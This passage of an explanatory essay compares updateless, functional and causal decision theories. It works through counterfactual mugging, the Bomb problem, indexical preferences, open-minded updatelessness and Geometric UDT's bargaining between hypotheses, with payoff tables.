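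The comparison with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost can't take back her bet, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still save its life for $100. Schwarz makes a similar point about a blackmailer who will keep a ruinous secret for $1. She would probably have left you alone if you were known to refuse, but once she asks for the money, you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing to pay is insane, though he accepts that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

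MacAskill also argues that judging choices by a prior gives absurd advice in ordinary cases. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks a theory that maximises expected utility by your prior would still have you order avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn, and that even by the prior, "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always order avocado". This answer is correct, and it shows that an updateless agent usually behaves like one that updates. They differ only when something else, such as a predictor, responds to what the agent would do in a situation it might not face.

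In game theory, one can require a plan to be best at every point where the player might have to choose, or only to be best overall. Demski notes that CDT's advice in Bomb meets the first requirement and FDT's meets the second. Supporters of the two theories can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which requirement is the right standard of rationality.

### Why a policy theory needs a prior

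An agent that ranks policies also needs an input that CDT and EDT do without. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, let t be the probability of tails before the toss. A policy of paying $100 on heads, which earns $10,000 on tails, is then worth

10,000t − 100(1 − t) = 10,100t − 100

| Probability of tails before the toss | Value of a policy of paying | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | pay |
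| 0.01 | $1 | pay |
| 0.001 | −$89.90 | refuse |

Once the agent sees heads, it is certain of heads in all three cases. Its options, the result it expects from each option, and its preferences are also the same across the cases. A theory whose advice depends only on the agent's present beliefs, preferences and options must therefore give the same advice in every case. If the theory recommends paying, an agent that follows it loses $89.90 on average in the last case. If it recommends refusing, the agent gives up $4,950 in the first. No theory of this kind can match every rival theory on every fair problem.

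A theory that gives weight to tails after the agent knows that the coin landed heads is using a prior, even if it gets that weight from the agent's memory that the coin was fair.

A coin's known chance supplies the prior, but most questions have no known chance. For those, a designer could write a prior into the agent, or the agent could use its earliest beliefs or a general rule, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. These methods can produce priors that lead to opposite acts. Suppose two UDT agents see heads, and one's prior for tails is 0.5 while the other's is 0.001. The first pays and the second refuses, and neither wants to bind itself. We therefore can't use reflective stability to decide which prior is right.

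Philosophers disagree about what an agent should infer from the fact that it exists. UDT treats their different answers as different preferences about how much each possibility matters. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai asks whether that is correct and, if so, where those preferences come from.

The prior also has to include some mathematics. The advice can depend on which mathematical truths the prior includes, as with the mugger who uses a digit of π, and nobody has a general rule for choosing those truths. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent that keeps its early commitments is coordinating with earlier selves who had worse opinions about which policies are good.

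### Preferences about "me, here, now"

Reflective stability also restricts what an agent may want. Dai argues that indexical preferences, which refer to "me", "here" or "now", are not stable under reflection. An example is wanting not to be in pain oneself, whatever happens to anyone else.

Suppose somebody is going to copy a selfish agent and put one of the two resulting agents, chosen at random, in a room with a button. Pressing the button gives that agent $10 and takes $100 from the other. Before the copying, the agent thinks it is equally likely to end up as either one. It values a policy of pressing at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −$45, so it would pay up to $45 to have the button removed. The agent that wakes up beside the button cares only about its own money, so it presses the button.

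A better decision theory wouldn't remove this conflict, because the agent's ranking of whole worlds has changed. At first it dislikes the world in which one copy gains $10 and the other loses $100. Afterwards it prefers that world, because "me" now refers to the copy that gains. An agent that cared equally about both copies wouldn't press the button at either time.

UDT avoids the problem by excluding indexical preferences. Its utility function assigns a number to a history of the world, and nothing in that history marks one person as "me". But people seem to have indexical preferences, so we can't use UDT to advise them without first changing what they want.

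The reader who asks what the simulated agent sees in Bomb uses the case to show how much it matters whether an agent is selfish. If both the real agent and the simulation see a bomb, an agent that sees one doesn't know which it is. A selfish agent can reason that if it is the simulation, its choice makes no difference to it, because the simulation will end anyway. If it is real, taking Left will kill it, so it should take Right. UDT makes a simulated agent care about what happens to the real one, so it can't reproduce this reasoning.

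Another reader replies that, before it opened its eyes, the selfish agent would have wanted to bind itself to taking Left. That is true, but the agent can answer that it made no such commitment and that Right is rational given what it wants now. The first reader thinks this answer stands unless someone can show that indexical preferences are mistaken. The agent could make its preference compatible with UDT by caring, from now on, only about copies that see the bomb without having bound themselves. It would then take Right, but it would care about a strange class of copies instead of itself.

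The same reader thinks excluding indexical preferences is acceptable when designing an artificial agent, because there seems to be no reason to make one selfish in this way. This exclusion is harder to justify in a theory meant for people.

### Ways out

One can respond to these conflicts by ranking the requirements, limiting the problems to which they apply, or asking only for good results in the long run. Two papers also propose compromises. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, and *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) has the hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other.

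| Way out | What it gives up | Who accepts this |
|---|---|---|
| Put the best act first | freedom from any reason to bind oneself | MacAskill, Schwarz |
| Put the best policy first | Guaranteed Payoffs | Yudkowsky and Soares, Demski |
| Restrict the problems | good results outside the chosen class | Yudkowsky and Soares, Demski |
| Ask for success in the limit | any guarantee about a single choice | Oesterheld and colleagues |
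| Open-minded updatelessness | full protection against exploitation | Macé and colleagues |
| Geometric UDT | the best average result by the agent's own prior | Demski |

MacAskill can give priority to the best act because he treats which character to have as a separate question. Schwarz would deal with blackmail, as with the clones' dilemma, by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. This works, but it leaves open what somebody who dislikes ruin more than submission should do. Schwarz's agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises in worlds like ours.

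People who put the best policy first often do so because a designer who checks an agent's properties today wants them to last. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. A designer who puts policy first must also accept an agent that would, in very rare cases, knowingly take the bomb.

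Guaranteed Payoffs can still fail when a theory's claims are restricted to a narrower class of problems. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims to fair problems, but Bomb seems fair, since the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski claims more precisely that UDT is optimal by its prior in single-player games where the rules give every probability and nobody is uncertain about mathematics. Bomb can be written as such a game too, so UDT still violates Guaranteed Payoffs there.

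A causal decision theorist could instead exclude every problem in which something responds to what the agent would do in a situation it may never face. In the remaining problems, taking the best act after each observation is also the best policy, so the conflict disappears. But this excludes Parfit's hitchhiker, which many people consider a reasonable test.

Oesterheld and colleagues require success in the limit because they can then prove, without assuming logical omniscience, that an agent will learn to do well. Their criterion doesn't apply to Bomb, because the agent faces it only once. It also relies on the agent trying options it thinks are bad, and Benson-Tilsen notes that this seems to conflict directly with the requirement not to explore dangerously.

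### Revising the prior for new possibilities

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives an example of how stubborn an ordinary UDT agent can be. A mugger asks for $100 after a coin lands heads, and the agent pays. The next week she returns with the same offer, based on the same toss. The agent's prior still gives each side a probability of one half, so the calculation hasn't changed and it pays again. If she comes every week for a year, the agent will pay $5,200 over one toss whose result it has known since the first week.

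The agent in this example knew what might happen. Macé and colleagues consider an agent that commits itself before it has thought of some important possibility, perhaps because of a commitment race. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan even after it thinks of the possibility. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about. It does not condition this prior on what it has seen, and it adopts the policy that is best by the prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

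They illustrate this with a game of Chicken. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her perfectly. If she would dare whatever he does, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. She therefore plans always to dare. She has not considered that the opponent might be "crazy" and dare whatever she does, and this occurs to her only after she sees him dare.

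Let c be the probability of a crazy opponent in her revised prior. A policy of always daring is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 0.1. If she gives the two types equal weight, always daring is worth −5, so she should swerve.

| Alice | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: always dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded: swerves once she thinks of the crazy type | −1 | −1 | −1 |

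An open-minded agent is still updateless. If c were 0.05, Alice would dare even after seeing her opponent dare, because under the revised prior the expected payoff is −0.5 for daring and −1 for swerving. A normal opponent would have foreseen this and swerved, so an opponent who dares must be crazy, and Alice would crash.

Being open-minded also lets a normal opponent exploit her. He can foresee that daring will make her think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They also define a version that goes back to the old plan whenever revising it would lead to exploitation. In the example, that version always dares and gets −5 on average. They prefer the exploitable version, which does better here, though its advantage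 would be only 0.1 if c were 0.11.

The proposal doesn't explain how to choose the new prior. One suggestion is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but critics object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues also leave the handling of new logical insights for later work. An open-minded agent also isn't always reflectively stable. If others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, it is a more effective commitment, so the agent may want to become closed-minded.

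### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* addresses a case in which an updateless agent learns something important and ignores it. Demski imagines a machine that must serve people's values but doesn't yet know what they are. There is an equal chance that people value puppies or rainbows, and the machine will soon find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies.

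If people care only about their own world, UDT finds out what they value and makes that, as one would want. This is the best policy under the prior, worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth 50.

Now suppose people care just as much about what the machine would have made if their values had been different. Demski calls such preferences "nosy neighbors". They are hard to rule out because one world might contain a detailed simulation of the other. The policies then have the following values.

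| What the machine makes | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| always rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| whichever people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT chooses to make rainbows always. If people turn out to value puppies, the machine knows this and makes rainbows anyway.

Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The machine first works out the fallback, which is what each hypothesis would get under a policy that updates on the evidence, here 90 and 100. The machine then looks for a policy that maximises the product of the gains over the fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution. In this example, any change that gives one hypothesis more gives the other less, so the machine keeps to the fallback and makes whatever people value.

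When both can gain, the rule favours balanced gains. Suppose one change would add 20 to the puppy hypothesis and 10 to the rainbow hypothesis, and another would add 5 and 30. The products of the gains are 200 and 150, so the machine chooses the first, although the second is better on average.

The result still maximises expected utility for some prior, but not necessarily the agent's own. In the puppy example, a prior of about 52.6% for puppies would make all the policies in the table equally good. Demski calls this kind of prior "fair" and the 50% prior "honest". Under the honest prior, the machine gives up 5 points on average to avoid ignoring either hypothesis.

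One commenter argues that nothing needs fixing, because if people care about both worlds equally and rainbows are easier to make, the machine should make rainbows. Demski replies that this is right if the 50–50 split describes what people want, but wrong if it describes uncertainty about their true values. In the second case, he says, we know that *Geometric UDT* serves those values better whatever they are. This is true compared with the fallback, since no hypothesis can lose by the bargain, but not compared with ordinary UDT. If people value rainbows, always making rainbows gives them 200 and the bargain gives them 100. The case for the bargain is that it insures against the worst outcome, and whether that is worth losing 5 points on average depends on one's attitude to risk.

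The proposal also depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the heads hypothesis $100 below its fallback, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both outcomes, paying raises its expected value by $4,950, so the agent pays. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which uncertainties the agent should bargain over.

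Demski also points out that if two hypotheses about people's values are exact opposites, no change can be an improvement under both, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero. The rule then can't recommend even a change that is better under every other hypothesis and neutral under those two. He expects this to be common when the agent considers a very broad range of possible values, as systems built by machine learning often would. He suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values, but doesn't specify how to choose the coalition.
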